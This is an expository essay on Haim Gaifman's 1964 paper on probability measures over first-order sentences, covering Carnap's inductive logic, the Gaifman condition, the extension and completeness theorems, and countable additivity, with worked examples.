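# Gaifman's 1964 "Concerning Measures in First Order Calculi": probabilities on first-order sentences and the extension theorem

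## Probabilities on sentences: the coherence conditions and the work before 1964

First-order logic is the formal language in which mathematicians and logicians usually state their theories. It can describe particular named things, and it can express general claims using two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A probability on such a language assigns each sentence a number from 0 to 1, under a few rules that keep the numbers consistent with logic. In *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, the logician Haim Gaifman (1964) worked out how to do this for every sentence, including quantified ones, over a domain of any size. The paper appeared in March 1964 on pages 1–18 of volume 2 of the *Israel Journal of Mathematics*, and the citation database Scopus lists 202 later works that cite it.

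Textbook probability theory, in the form Andrei Kolmogorov gave it, assigns probabilities to sets of possible outcomes, and "and", "or" and "not" become operations on those sets. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, give a reason for starting from sentences instead: people always describe events in some language, so we can just as well assign probabilities to the descriptions. This approach still fits Kolmogorov's framework, since every sentence corresponds to the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The advantage of using sentences is that they have a grammar, so one can ask how the probability of a complicated sentence depends on the probabilities of simple ones.

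### A language with one predicate and two names

Let F stand for "is faulty", and let a and b name two lamps. F(a), "lamp a is faulty", is an atomic statement. We can build longer sentences from atomic statements using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A sentence that uses nothing else is quantifier-free. We can also use a variable x and a quantifier to write ∃xF(x), "something is faulty", and ∀xF(x), "everything is faulty". The language is first-order because its quantifiers range over individuals such as lamps, not over properties of lamps.

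A structure for these sentences specifies a domain of individuals, which individual each name refers to, and which individuals are F. Every sentence is either true or false in a given structure. The domain may also contain unnamed individuals, which cause most of the later difficulties. For example, in a structure with a third, unnamed lamp, ∃xF(x) can be true while F(a) and F(b) are both false.

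A sentence is provable if it follows from the rules of logic alone, such as F(a) ∨ ¬F(a) or "if F(a) then ∃xF(x)". By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, the provable sentences are exactly those true in every structure. Two sentences φ and ψ are equivalent if "φ if and only if ψ" is provable, and incompatible if ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is provable.

### The coherence conditions

A coherent measure is an assignment μ of numbers from 0 to 1 to sentences that meets these conditions:

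- Equivalence: if φ and ψ are equivalent, then μ(φ) = μ(ψ).
- Certainty: if φ is provable, then μ(φ) = 1.
- Additivity: if φ and ψ are incompatible, then μ(φ ∨ ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ).

The equivalence condition is redundant because it follows from certainty and additivity. If φ and ψ are equivalent, then φ is incompatible with ¬ψ and φ ∨ ¬ψ is provable, so μ(φ) + μ(¬ψ) = 1 by certainty and additivity. Likewise, μ(ψ) + μ(¬ψ) = 1. Subtracting the two equations gives μ(φ) = μ(ψ). Gaifman and Snir still list the condition, which is useful because it makes explicit that equivalent sentences must have the same probability, even if no one has yet noticed that they are equivalent.

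The familiar rules of probability follow. Since φ and ¬φ are incompatible and φ ∨ ¬φ is provable, μ(¬φ) = 1 − μ(φ), and a contradiction has probability 0. If φ implies ψ, then ψ is equivalent to φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ¬φ), whose disjuncts are incompatible, so μ(ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ ∧ ¬φ) ≥ μ(φ). A sentence is therefore at least as probable as any sentence that implies it.

For the two lamps there are four ways in which the atomic facts can turn out. A state description is a conjunction that settles all of them for a given finite list of names. Here are the four, with weights that might suit two lamps from the same factory batch:

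| State description | μ |
|---|---|
| F(a) ∧ F(b) | 0.4 |
| F(a) ∧ ¬F(b) | 0.1 |
| ¬F(a) ∧ F(b) | 0.1 |
| ¬F(a) ∧ ¬F(b) | 0.4 |

The sentence F(a) ∨ F(b) is true in the top three rows, so μ(F(a) ∨ F(b)) = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. F(a) is true in the top two rows, so μ(F(a)) = 0.5, and by symmetry μ(F(b)) = 0.5. The conditional probability of F(b) given F(a) is the probability of both divided by the probability of F(a), or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Someone who finds lamp a faulty should therefore raise the probability that lamp b is faulty from 0.5 to 0.8. If all four weights were 0.25, finding lamp a faulty would leave the probability for lamp b at 0.5.

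The weights of the state descriptions determine the probability of every quantifier-free sentence about a and b. The truth of such a sentence depends only on which atomic statements are true, so the sentence is equivalent to the disjunction of the state descriptions in which it holds. These state descriptions are mutually incompatible, so the probability of the sentence is the sum of their weights. Gaifman and Snir use the same argument in their own setting, where the probabilities of conjunctions of atomic and negated atomic statements determine all the others.

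The number of state descriptions grows fast (16 for one predicate and four names, 512 for a single two-place relation and three names), but the weights are still simple to extend. Adding a third lamp c splits each row of the table into a row with F(c) and a row with ¬F(c), and the two new weights must add up to the old one. Any way of continuing these splits indefinitely with non-negative weights gives a coherent measure on the quantifier-free sentences about an infinite list of names.

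### Finite and countable additivity

Applied repeatedly, the additivity condition covers any finite list of mutually incompatible sentences. Kolmogorov's theory has a stronger axiom, countable additivity, which also makes the probability of a countably infinite union of disjoint events the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians also study measures that are additive only over finite lists, and *Finitely Additive Measures on Boolean Algebras* (Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata 2025) gives a recent account of them. Gaifman used "measure" in the finitely additive sense. A companion paper from the same year, *Concerning Measures on Boolean Algebras* (Gaifman 1964), defines a measure as a finitely additive function that assigns 1 to the largest element.

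A lottery with one ticket for every natural number shows the difference between finite and countable additivity. If all tickets are equally likely to win, each must have probability 0, because any positive number added often enough exceeds 1. Some ticket is certain to win, so the set of all tickets has probability 1. Countable additivity rules this lottery out, because it requires the probability of that set to be the sum of infinitely many zeros, which is 0. Finite additivity permits the lottery, because it implies probability 0 for every finite set of tickets but not for the infinite set of all tickets.

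Sentences are finite strings of symbols, so the infinite disjunction F(a₁) ∨ F(a₂) ∨ ... is not a sentence, and conditions on the probabilities of sentences cannot be stated directly in terms of it. This causes no problem among quantifier-free sentences. Suppose one of them, θ, is true exactly when some member of an infinite list ψ₁, ψ₂, ... of mutually incompatible quantifier-free sentences is true. Then θ, ¬ψ₁, ¬ψ₂ and so on cannot all be true together. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, some finite subset of these sentences is already inconsistent, so θ implies a disjunction of finitely many ψ's. Any other ψ implies θ but is incompatible with every ψ in that disjunction, so it is a contradiction and has probability 0. The infinite sum of the ψ's probabilities therefore has only finitely many nonzero terms. Gaifman and Snir use this argument for languages without function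 symbols (expressions such as "the neighbour of x").

If every individual has a name, ∃xF(x) is true exactly when some F(aᵢ) is. But when there are infinitely many individuals, ∃xF(x) is not in general equivalent to any finite disjunction of the F(aᵢ).

### Carnap's programme

According to Gaifman and Snir, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a programme of defining probabilities on formal sentences. Carnap wanted a logic of induction, in which logic alone would determine how strongly evidence e confirms a hypothesis h, just as it determines whether e entails h. Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) gives the construction for a language with N named individuals. Each state description has a positive number as its measure, and these numbers sum to 1. The measure of any other sentence is the sum of the measures of the state descriptions in which it holds. The degree to which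 e confirms h is the measure of "e and h" divided by the measure of e. In the lamp table, which is an example of this construction, F(a) confirms F(b) to degree 0.8.

Carnap thought these conditions alone were "quite useless for application", because they fix hardly any values except 0 and 1, so he added requirements to narrow the choice. One was symmetry, which means that swapping names must leave the probabilities unchanged. The lamp table is symmetrical, since its two mixed rows both have probability 0.1. Carnap then selected a single measure from the symmetrical ones. Gaifman and Snir call the symmetry assumption extremely restrictive, and it surely is for a general theory of probability on sentences, because it excludes any case in which the individuals are known to differ or stand in some order.

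The languages in Carnap's 1945 paper have both quantifiers and relations between several individuals, although Gaifman and Snir also describe his languages as having only one-place predicates and no quantifiers. Their description fits the worked-out theory better. Paris and Vencovská note in *Pure Inductive Logic* (2015) that Carnap and others worked with one-place predicates, and that the field continued to do so, with very few exceptions, until the end of the twentieth century.

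Carnap defined the measure of a sentence in the language with infinitely many individuals as the limit of its measures in the languages with N individuals as N grows, and added that the definition applies only "where the specified limits exist". In the language with N individuals, ∀xF(x) amounts to F(a₁) ∧ ... ∧ F(a_N). If each individual is F with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the conjunction has probability 0.9 to the power N. This is about 0.35 for ten individuals and under 0.00003 for a hundred, and the limit is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* supplement on Carnap counts this among the better-known problems of the approach, because a universal law of physics may end up with probability 0 regardless of what a physicist thinks of it. Carnap responded by speaking of confirming the next instance of the law instead of the law itself.

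The proviso about limits also matters, as an example shows. Let R(x,y) mean "x is wired to y", and consider ∀x∃yR(x,y), "everything is wired to something". For each number N of individuals, put weight 0.9 on the arrangement in which a₁ and a₂ are wired to each other, a₃ and a₄ to each other, and so on in pairs. Spread the remaining 0.1 by tossing a fair coin for every atomic statement, so that each state description gets a positive weight. When N is even, everything in the paired arrangement has a partner, and the sentence has a probability near 1. When N is odd, the last individual has no partner, and the probability drops to about 0.1. The probabilities keep alternating as N grows, so they have no limit, even though everything has a partner in the infinite paired arrangement. Averaging the measure for each N over all renamings of the individuals makes it symmetrical but doesn't help, because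 the sentence contains no names and its probability stays the same.

In *A logical measure function* (1953), John Kemeny extended the limit idea to richer languages, including ones that quantify over properties, and dropped the requirement that atomic statements be logically independent. Kemeny assigned each sentence a function of the number n of individuals and then took the limit, which gave the same results as Carnap's method wherever that method applied. The paper did not prove the series expansion on which the existence of the limit depended. Kemeny's construction also gave only one particular measure, chosen in advance. Neither Carnap nor Kemeny had a rule for extending an arbitrary coherent measure on the quantifier-free sentences to the quantified ones.

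### Extending a measure

Mathematicians had meanwhile studied how to extend measures in general on Boolean algebras, which are systems of elements with operations that behave like "and", "or" and "not". The sentences of a language form a Boolean algebra once equivalent sentences count as a single element, which the equivalence condition allows. Horn and Tarski (1948), in *Measures in Boolean algebras*, asked when a measure on part of an algebra extends to more of it. Georgescu (2001), in *Some Model Theory for Probability Structures*, states the result most directly relevant to logic. For a measure m on a subalgebra and an element e outside it, the inner measure of e is the supremum of m over the elements of the subalgebra that imply e, and the outer measure is the infimum of m over those that e implies. Then m extends to a measure that gives e the value r if and only if r lies between the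 inner and outer measures, inclusive.

Łoś and Marczewski's *Extensions of measure* (1949) gave explicit formulas for the two extreme extensions, and Magidor and Plebanek's *On Boolean algebras with strictly positive measures* (2018) restates them. One extension assigns the new element its outer measure, and the other assigns it its inner measure. Weighted averages of the two extensions give every value in between.

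So an extension always exists, and usually there are many. For example, we can extend the table's probabilities for quantifier-free sentences about lamps a and b to ∃xF(x), "something is faulty". The most probable of those sentences that implies ∃xF(x) is F(a) ∨ F(b), so the inner measure is 0.6. The outer measure is 1, because ∃xF(x) implies only the provable sentences among them, since the faulty lamp might be a third one. Every number from 0.6 to 1 is a coherent probability for ∃xF(x).

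Gaifman first wrote about probabilities on first-order sentences in a two-page abstract, "Probability models and the completeness theorem", for the 1960 International Congress for Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science. Gaifman and Snir credit this abstract with the idea of using a full first-order language with arbitrary probabilities, and with the first appearance of the condition that ties an existential sentence to finite lists of its named instances. Without some such condition, the probabilities of the instances need not determine that of the existential sentence, even if every individual has a name. Let a₁, a₂, ... name everything in an infinite domain, and let each F(aᵢ) have probability 0, as in the lottery. Every finite disjunction of these statements then has probability 0, but the outer measure of ∃xF(x) is 1, and the coherence conditions allow its probability to be any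 number from 0 to 1.

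## The 1964 condition on quantifiers and the extension theorem

Coherence alone leaves a range of possible probabilities for ∃xF(x), so Gaifman added a condition that picks out one of them. Start with a set U of individuals, the domain, and add a name for every member of U to the language L. Call the resulting language L(U). The Gaifman condition, as Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it in 1966, applies to every formula φ(x) of L(U) in which x is the only free variable, even if φ contains quantifiers of its own:

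μ(∃xφ(x)) = sup μ(φ(a₁) ∨ ... ∨ φ(aₙ)),

where the supremum runs over all finite lists a₁, ..., aₙ of names. Half of this equation is already a consequence of coherence. Each of the disjunctions implies ∃xφ(x), so the probability of ∃xφ(x) can't be below the supremum. The condition adds that it can't be above it either. If φ has no quantifiers, this value is the inner measure described earlier, so ∃xF(x) gets probability 0.6 in the lamp table if lamps a and b are the whole domain.

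A matching rule for "for all" follows, because ∀xφ(x) is equivalent to ¬∃x¬φ(x). Its probability is 1 minus the supremum for ¬φ, which works out as

μ(∀xφ(x)) = inf μ(φ(a₁) ∧ ... ∧ φ(aₙ)).

When U is countable, we can list its names as a₁, a₂, ... and replace the supremum with the limit of μ(φ(a₁) ∨ ... ∨ φ(aₙ)) as n grows. Most later authors write the condition this way.

An infinite sequence of independent fair coin tosses shows why the condition uses disjunctions rather than single instances. Let F(aᵢ) mean "toss i lands heads". The supremum over single instances is 0.5, but F(a₁) ∨ F(a₂) has probability 0.75, and ∃xF(x) must be at least as probable as that. The disjunction of the first n instances has probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, so ∃xF(x) gets probability 1.

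### A faulty lamp without a name

A measure can be coherent and still violate the condition. Let A be a structure that contains working lamps named a₁, a₂, ... and one faulty lamp with no name, and let F(x) mean that x is faulty. The measure that gives each sentence probability 1 if it is true in A and 0 if it is false is coherent, because provable sentences are true in A and two incompatible sentences are never both true there. Every finite disjunction of the sentences F(aᵢ) has probability 0, but ∃xF(x) has probability 1.

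Now let B be the same structure without the nameless lamp. Truth in B gives another coherent measure, in which ∃xF(x) has probability 0. The same atomic statements are true in A and B, so the two measures agree on every quantifier-free sentence. Any weighted average of the two also agrees with them on those sentences, and if A has weight 0.3, the average gives ∃xF(x) probability 0.3. Of these measures, only the one given by B satisfies the Gaifman condition.

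Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, describe in general terms what the condition excludes. They work in higher-order logic, which also has quantifiers over properties and functions. There the condition in effect restricts probabilities to "separating" interpretations, in which any two different properties differ on something the language can name. The interpretation A is not separating. Only the nameless lamp is faulty in A, so nothing the language can name distinguishes the property of being faulty from the property of being both faulty and not faulty, which nothing has.

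### The extension theorem

Let L be a first-order language without function symbols, and let U be any non-empty set. Then every coherent measure on the quantifier-free sentences of L(U) has exactly one extension to all sentences of L(U) that is coherent and meets the Gaifman condition.

Later authors usually cite the theorem for a countable list of names that covers the whole domain. Kließ and Paris (2013), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, state it for one-place predicates, and Landes, Paris and Vencovská (2008), in *Language Invariance and Spectrum Exchangeability in Inductive Logic*, for relations with any number of places. Gaifman's own version was more general, since it allowed any set as the domain, as Gaifman and Snir note. The theorem lets people work with state descriptions alone. Howarth (2015), in *New Rationality Principles in Pure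 Inductive Logic*, uses it to get a probability for every sentence of the language from weights for the state descriptions. Howarth's language has no equality sign, which also keeps the proof short.

We prove that there is at most one extension by induction on the number of quantifier blocks. Every sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, grouped into blocks of the same kind. For example, ∃x∃y∀z has two blocks. Suppose the quantifier-free probabilities fix the probability of every sentence with at most n blocks. Take a sentence ∃xψ(x) with n + 1 blocks, where ψ begins with "for all". By the Gaifman condition, its probability is the supremum of the probabilities of the disjunctions ψ(a₁) ∨ ... ∨ ψ(aₘ). Each disjunction is equivalent to a sentence with n blocks, because we can move the quantifiers of its parts to the front together. For instance, ∀yR(a,y) ∨ ∀zR(b,z)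 is equivalent to ∀y∀z(R(a,y) ∨ R(b,z)). By the induction hypothesis, the quantifier-free probabilities fix the probabilities of these disjunctions, and therefore their supremum. If the sentence begins with several "there exists" quantifiers, we apply the condition once for each. If it begins with "for all", we find the probability of its negation and subtract from 1. The argument works for U of any size.

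To prove that an extension exists when U is countable, Gaifman and Snir move from sentences to sets of structures. They consider all structures with domain U in which each name refers to its own individual. Each such structure is determined by which atomic sentences are true in it. For each quantifier-free sentence θ, they assign the probability μ(θ) to the set [θ] of structures in which θ is true. This gives a finitely additive measure on these sets.

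Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result in measure theory, extends such a measure to a countably additive one on a larger family of sets closed under complements and countable unions. The theorem requires only that if A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ ... are sets from the original family and no structure belongs to all of them, then their probabilities tend to 0.

Compactness guarantees this, as it did earlier for infinite lists of quantifier-free sentences. Suppose none of the sets Aᵢ is empty. Since the sets are nested, any finite number of the corresponding sentences can be true together, so by compactness some assignment of truth values to the atomic statements makes all the sentences true. That assignment is a structure that belongs to every Aᵢ. So if no structure belongs to all the sets, one of them must be empty, and from that point on the probabilities are exactly 0.

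We can now use the larger family to assign probabilities to quantified sentences. Everything in U has a name, so ∃xφ(x) is true in one of these structures exactly when φ(a) is true for some a in U. So [∃xφ(x)] is the union of the sets [φ(a)], and since this union is countable, it belongs to the larger family. Repeating this step shows that the set for every sentence of L(U) belongs to the family, and we give each sentence the probability of its set. The coherence conditions hold. The Gaifman condition also holds because, under a countably additive measure, the probability of a countable union is the limit of the probabilities of its finite subunions.

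If U is uncountable, this last step fails. For example, let U be the interval of real numbers from 0 to 1, choose a point uniformly at random, and let F be true only of that point. The probability that the chosen point is in any given finite list is 0, so the Gaifman condition gives ∃xF(x) probability 0. But some point is always chosen, so the ordinary, countably additive description gives it probability 1. For uncountable domains, then, the condition requires more than countable additivity. Gaifman and Snir observe that in this case the theorem yields measures that the usual constructions of measure theory don't produce, and they leave open how far these match probabilities that arise naturally in statistics.

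The theorem still holds for any U, and one way to prove it is to treat two events as the same if they differ only by an event of probability 0. Any family of events, however large, then has a least upper bound, and some countable subfamily has the same least upper bound. If we interpret "there exists" as this least upper bound instead of as a union, the laws of logic still hold, and ∃xφ(x) gets the probability that the Gaifman condition requires. In the random-point example, all the events F(a) count as the impossible event, so their least upper bound does too.

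### Sentences with two quantifiers

Let R(x,y) again mean "x is wired to y", let U be countably infinite, and suppose a fair coin decides each atomic statement independently. For a fixed individual a, the disjunction R(a,b₁) ∨ ... ∨ R(a,bₙ) has probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so ∃yR(a,y) has probability 1. Any finite conjunction of the sentences ∃yR(a,y), for different individuals a, therefore also has probability 1. The probability of ∀x∃yR(x,y), "everything is wired to something", is the infimum over these conjunctions, which is 1.

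Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y∀xR(x,y), which says that there is something to which everything bears the relation R. For a fixed b, the conjunction R(a₁,b) ∧ ... ∧ R(aₙ,b) has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ∀xR(x,b) has probability 0. Any finite disjunction of such sentences also has probability 0, and therefore so does ∃y∀xR(x,y).

With N individuals instead of infinitely many, the first sentence has probability (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴺ and the second has probability 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴺ. These are about 0.56 and 0.44 for two individuals, and about 0.99 and 0.01 for ten. Other sentences also approach their probabilities in the infinite case. Fagin (1976), in *Probabilities on Finite Models*, proved that for any first-order sentence without names or function symbols, the fraction of structures on N individuals in which it is true tends to 0 or 1 as N grows.

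Limits over finite domains may not exist, though, which is why Carnap's method gave ∀x∃yR(x,y) no value in the earlier example with 0.9 of the weight on a paired arrangement and 0.1 on coin tosses. The Gaifman condition applies directly to the infinite domain. For a fixed individual a, once a disjunction of n instances of R(a,y) includes a's partner, its probability is 0.9 + 0.1(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which tends to 1. So ∃yR(a,y) has probability 1 for every a, and therefore ∀x∃yR(x,y) does too. This method always gives a value because bounded sets of numbers always have a supremum and an infimum.

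It can still give a universal law probability 0, as Carnap's method did when each individual was F with probability 0.9 independently of the rest. This results from the independence assumption, and a different choice of quantifier-free probabilities avoids it. If half the weight goes to the structure in which everything is F and half to fair coin tosses, then F(a₁) ∧ ... ∧ F(aₙ) has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ, and ∀xF(x) has probability 0.5. Given that ten individuals are F, the conditional probability of the law is 1024/1025, or about 0.999.

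So the quantifier-free probabilities fix the probability of every law, but someone choosing them may have to think about the laws first. In the interview collection *Probability and Statistics*, Gaifman concludes from Carnap's difficulty that if we want to be able to confirm general hypotheses, we have to choose the initial probabilities with that in mind, and that we can't expect considerations about quantifier-free sentences alone to make it possible. He calls Carnap's approach bottom-up and contrasts it with a top-down one, which starts from probabilities on all the sentences of a rich language.

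### Function symbols

With function symbols, unlike with relations alone, a probability on the quantifier-free sentences may have no extension that satisfies the Gaifman condition. In a language with equality, a name for every natural number and a function symbol f, let f(0) be the number of the winning ticket in the lottery described earlier. Each statement f(0) = j has probability 0. This is coherent on the quantifier-free sentences, because any finite number of the statements f(0) ≠ j can be true together. But ∃y(f(0) = y) is provable, so it must have probability 1, while the Gaifman condition gives it the supremum of a set of zeros, which is 0.

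Gaifman and Snir therefore add a requirement. For every function symbol f and every input n, the supremum of

μ(f(n) = j₁ ∨ ... ∨ f(n) = jₖ)

over all finite lists of possible values must be 1. (For a function of several arguments, n stands for a list of inputs.) If f(0) = j has probability 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾, for example, then the disjunctions for f(0) have probabilities 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and the requirement holds.

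The lottery shows why the requirement is necessary. To show that it is also sufficient, Gaifman and Snir replace f with a relation R_f(x,y), meaning "the value of f at x is y", and apply the theorem for languages without function symbols. The quantifier-free probabilities already rule out two different values for the same input. The added requirement gives ∃yR_f(n,y) probability 1 for every n. Since there are countably many inputs, with probability 1 R_f assigns exactly one value to each. We can then translate back to f.

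### Unnamed things and countable additivity

The names in L(U) are a technical device, so the condition doesn't depend on everyday languages having a name for everything. If U is the set of real numbers, then L(U) has a name for each of them, including those that nobody will ever write down. The main drawback is that we have to settle in advance which individuals there are. Someone who suspects that there are more lamps than those on the list can't express that doubt by leaving a lamp unnamed. They can instead let U contain all the possible lamps, add a predicate E for "exists", and ask about ∃x(E(x) ∧ F(x)).

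Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, offer several reasons for assuming a fixed domain in which everything has a name. An empiricist may hold that nothing should remain uncertain once every observation in an infinite sequence has been made. Someone with a more practical view may accept that other things exist but want inductive logic only for the countably many things we will actually encounter. Mercier and colleagues add that it is hard to make sense of the long-run behaviour of statistical methods without such a sequence. These are good reasons if "everything is F" means that every named thing is F, but they are much weaker for a law of physics, which is usually meant to cover things that nobody will ever observe.

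Hutter and colleagues point out that the Gaifman condition is also incompatible with open-mindedness, the requirement that every satisfiable sentence have positive probability. One might want this requirement because conditioning on evidence of positive probability can never raise a sentence's probability from 0. Suppose the only names are 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so on, where S is a function symbol for "the next one". The sentence "0 is F, the next one after any F is F, and something is not F" is satisfiable, because there could be an extra individual outside the sequence that is not F. But its first two parts imply that every named individual is F, so under the Gaifman condition the whole sentence has probability 0.

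The conflict arises only in some languages. Suppose L and U are countable, U is infinite, and the language has no function symbols or equality sign. Then every satisfiable sentence is true in some structure in which every element has a name. We can list the satisfiable sentences, choose one such structure for each, and give these structures the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The resulting measure meets the Gaifman condition and gives every satisfiable sentence a positive probability.

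Mercier and colleagues also make the stronger claim that assuming a fixed, fully named domain already entails the Gaifman condition. Their Proposition 3 concerns the structures whose domain consists of the named individuals c₁, c₂, .... Let P be a function that gives probability 1 to every sentence true in all these structures, and that gives the disjunction of any two sentences never true together in them the sum of their probabilities. According to the proposition, P must meet the Gaifman condition.

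This is incorrect. The proof uses a lemma, credited to Gaifman and Snir, that any such P comes from a countably additive measure on the structures. But their actual result, Basic Fact 1.3, covers only functions that meet the Gaifman condition, which is part of their definition of a probability. The lemma omits this assumption, and the proof then derives the condition from the lemma.

We can also construct a counterexample directly. For each n, let Eₙ be the set of these structures in which ∃xF(x) is true but F(c₁), ..., F(cₙ) are all false. No Eₙ is empty, since F(cₙ₊₁) can be true when F(c₁), ..., F(cₙ) are false, and each Eₙ contains the next. Some ultrafilter therefore contains all of them. An ultrafilter is a collection of sets of structures that contains exactly one of each set and its complement, contains the intersection of any two of its members, and contains every set that includes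 one of its members. Let P(φ) be 1 if the set of structures in which φ is true belongs to the ultrafilter, and 0 otherwise. This P meets both assumptions in Proposition 3, but it gives every finite disjunction of the F(cᵢ) probability 0 and ∃xF(x) probability 1.

The structure A with the nameless faulty lamp is a more concrete counterexample. A sentence mentions only finitely many lamps by name, so if it is true in A, it stays true when we redistribute the other names so that every lamp, including the faulty one, has a name. Any sentence true in every fully named structure is therefore also true in A. So truth in A meets both assumptions, even though A contains an unnamed lamp.

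A countably additive measure on the structures with a countable, fully named domain does meet the Gaifman condition, by the same argument about unions as in the existence proof. Conversely, by Basic Fact 1.3, every probability that meets the condition comes from a countably additive measure. Accepting the condition over such a domain therefore means accepting countable additivity. Mercier and colleagues dismiss the debate about countable additivity as irrelevant, arguing that the language has no infinite disjunctions, but their proposition fails precisely because finite additivity is weaker. Their theorems about arithmetic don't depend on that proposition.

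That debate therefore bears on the condition. According to Hutter and colleagues, some critics hold that countable additivity has no good philosophical justification, or that we don't need it because actual experience is always finite. Hutter and colleagues reply that it is usually much easier to first prove results about the infinite limit, which requires countable additivity, and then sharpen them into results about finite data. This is a good practical reason, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that a fair lottery over the natural numbers is possible. If F(aᵢ) means "ticket i wins", such a person gives every F(aᵢ) probability 0 and is certain that some ticket wins. But under the Gaifman condition, those probabilities make it certain that no ticket wins.

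## Measure-models, random structures and symmetry, 1964 to 2017

The extension theorem assumes a given domain of individuals. Gaifman's other main theorem starts from a coherent measure μ on all sentences of L, including quantified ones, and guarantees that a suitable domain exists. A measure-model consists of a domain U, which includes everything that L names, and a coherent measure on L(U) that meets the Gaifman condition. It is a measure-model of μ if its measure agrees with μ on every sentence of L. The theorem, which Georgescu calls the Gaifman completeness theorem, states that every coherent measure on L has a measure-model.

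For example, averaging the two lamp structures of the previous section gave ∃xF(x) probability 0.3, although every named lamp was certain to work. That measure violates the Gaifman condition on the domain of named lamps. We get a measure-model of it by adding one more lamp b to the domain and giving F(b) probability 0.3.

The same idea explains the range of probabilities that coherence allows. In the table for lamps a and b, ∃xF(x) could have any probability from 0.6 to 1. To get 0.8, we can add a third lamp that is faulty with probability 0.5 when a and b both work. Since they both work with probability 0.4, this adds 0.2 to the original 0.6. Georgescu proves more generally that every value between the inner and outer measures of a sentence is its probability in some measure-model. If we add individuals to a measure-model and keep the probabilities of quantifier-free sentences about the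 old ones, we can raise the probability of a sentence that begins with "there exists" and has no other quantifiers, but we cannot lower it.

### A proof by adding witnesses

The following proof is a reconstruction modelled on Leon Henkin's 1949 proof of Gödel's completeness theorem. Gaifman may have arranged the steps differently. However, Georgescu notes that the proof of Theorem 1 in the 1964 paper implicitly uses unions of growing chains of measure-models, and this proof also ends with a union.

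Given a sentence ∃xφ(x) of L, we add a new name c to the language and want φ(c) to have the same probability as ∃xφ(x), so that c acts as a witness. If φ(c) implies a sentence θ of L, then ∃xφ(x) also implies θ, because θ doesn't mention c. The outer measure of φ(c) is therefore μ(∃xφ(x)), and by Horn and Tarski's result we can extend μ so that φ(c) has this probability. We can then apply the same result repeatedly to extend μ to the other sentences that mention c.

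We do this for every existential sentence of L, with a new name each time. The new names create new existential sentences, such as ∃yR(c,y), so we repeat the procedure for each larger language, without end. Let U contain the names from all the rounds. Any sentence of L(U) mentions only finitely many names, so it gets its probability after finitely many rounds. Every existential sentence ∃xφ(x) now has a witness c in U with μ(φ(c)) = μ(∃xφ(x)). A finite disjunction of instances that includes φ(c) is at least as probable as φ(c) and at most as probable as ∃xφ(x), so the supremum in the Gaifman condition equals μ(∃xφ(x)).

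This measure-model meets the condition unusually strongly, because a single instance is always enough. For the infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, the construction adds an individual that is certain to be heads, even though each original toss has probability 0.5 of being heads.

Gödel's theorem is the case in which the only values are 0 and 1. Any consistent theory is part of a complete one, which contains every sentence or its negation. Give the sentences in the complete theory probability 1 and all others probability 0. This measure is coherent, and we can keep to the values 0 and 1 throughout the construction. A finite disjunction then has probability 1 only if one of its parts does, so ∃xφ(x) has probability 1 exactly when some φ(a) does. This is the usual rule for the truth of ∃xφ(x) in a structure where everything has a name. The measure-model is therefore an ordinary structure in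 which the theory is true. (If the language has an equality sign, several names may refer to the same individual.)

The theorem also bears on the dispute about countable additivity. If L is countable, then so is U, and the measure-model comes from a countably additive measure on structures. So someone who believes in a fair lottery over the natural numbers has a countably additive measure-model. But the winning ticket in that model is an extra individual, not one of the numbered tickets, which is surely not what they had in mind.

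Scott and Krauss extended Gaifman's work considerably, as Gaifman and Snir acknowledge. Their 1966 paper dealt with infinitary languages, which allow countably many formulas to be joined with "and" or "or". The infinite disjunction F(a₁) ∨ F(a₂) ∨ ... is a sentence of such a language, so countable additivity becomes a condition on the probabilities of sentences. These languages can also express "only finitely many things are F", which no first-order sentence can. Over a countable domain where everything has a name, the countably additive measure from the existence proof already assigns a probability to the set of structures in which each infinitary sentence is true.

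### The example of Rabin and Scott

A measure that takes only the values 0 and 1 on L may also have measure-models that are not ordinary structures. Fagin describes an example that Michael Rabin and Scott suggested to Gaifman, the coin-toss relation of the previous section with each name referring to its own individual.

Given an individual a, we can ask whether another individual y fits a given pattern, say R(a,y) and R(y,y) but not R(y,a). Three coin tosses decide whether a candidate fits, so each candidate fails with probability 7/8. The probability that all candidates fail is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.001, for fifty candidates, and it tends to 0 as the number of candidates grows. By the Gaifman condition, such a y exists with probability 1.

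The same argument works for any finite list of m individuals. A new individual can relate to them and to itself in 2²ᵐ⁺¹ ways. There is an extension axiom for each of these ways combined with each way the m individuals can relate to themselves and one another. It states that whenever m different individuals are related in the second way, a further individual is related to them and to itself in the first way. Each candidate fits with probability 1/2²ᵐ⁺¹, which is above 0 however long the list is, so every extension axiom has probability 1.

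Gaifman proved that these axioms form a complete theory. The main step is to show that any two countable structures A and B that satisfy all the axioms are isomorphic, meaning that we can match their individuals one to one so that R holds between the same pairs. We list the individuals of each structure and match the first individual of A with one in B that has the same relation to itself. Then we match the first unmatched individual of B with one in A that has the same relations to everything already matched. An extension axiom guarantees that there is one. Going back and forth in this way, we eventually match every individual in both lists.

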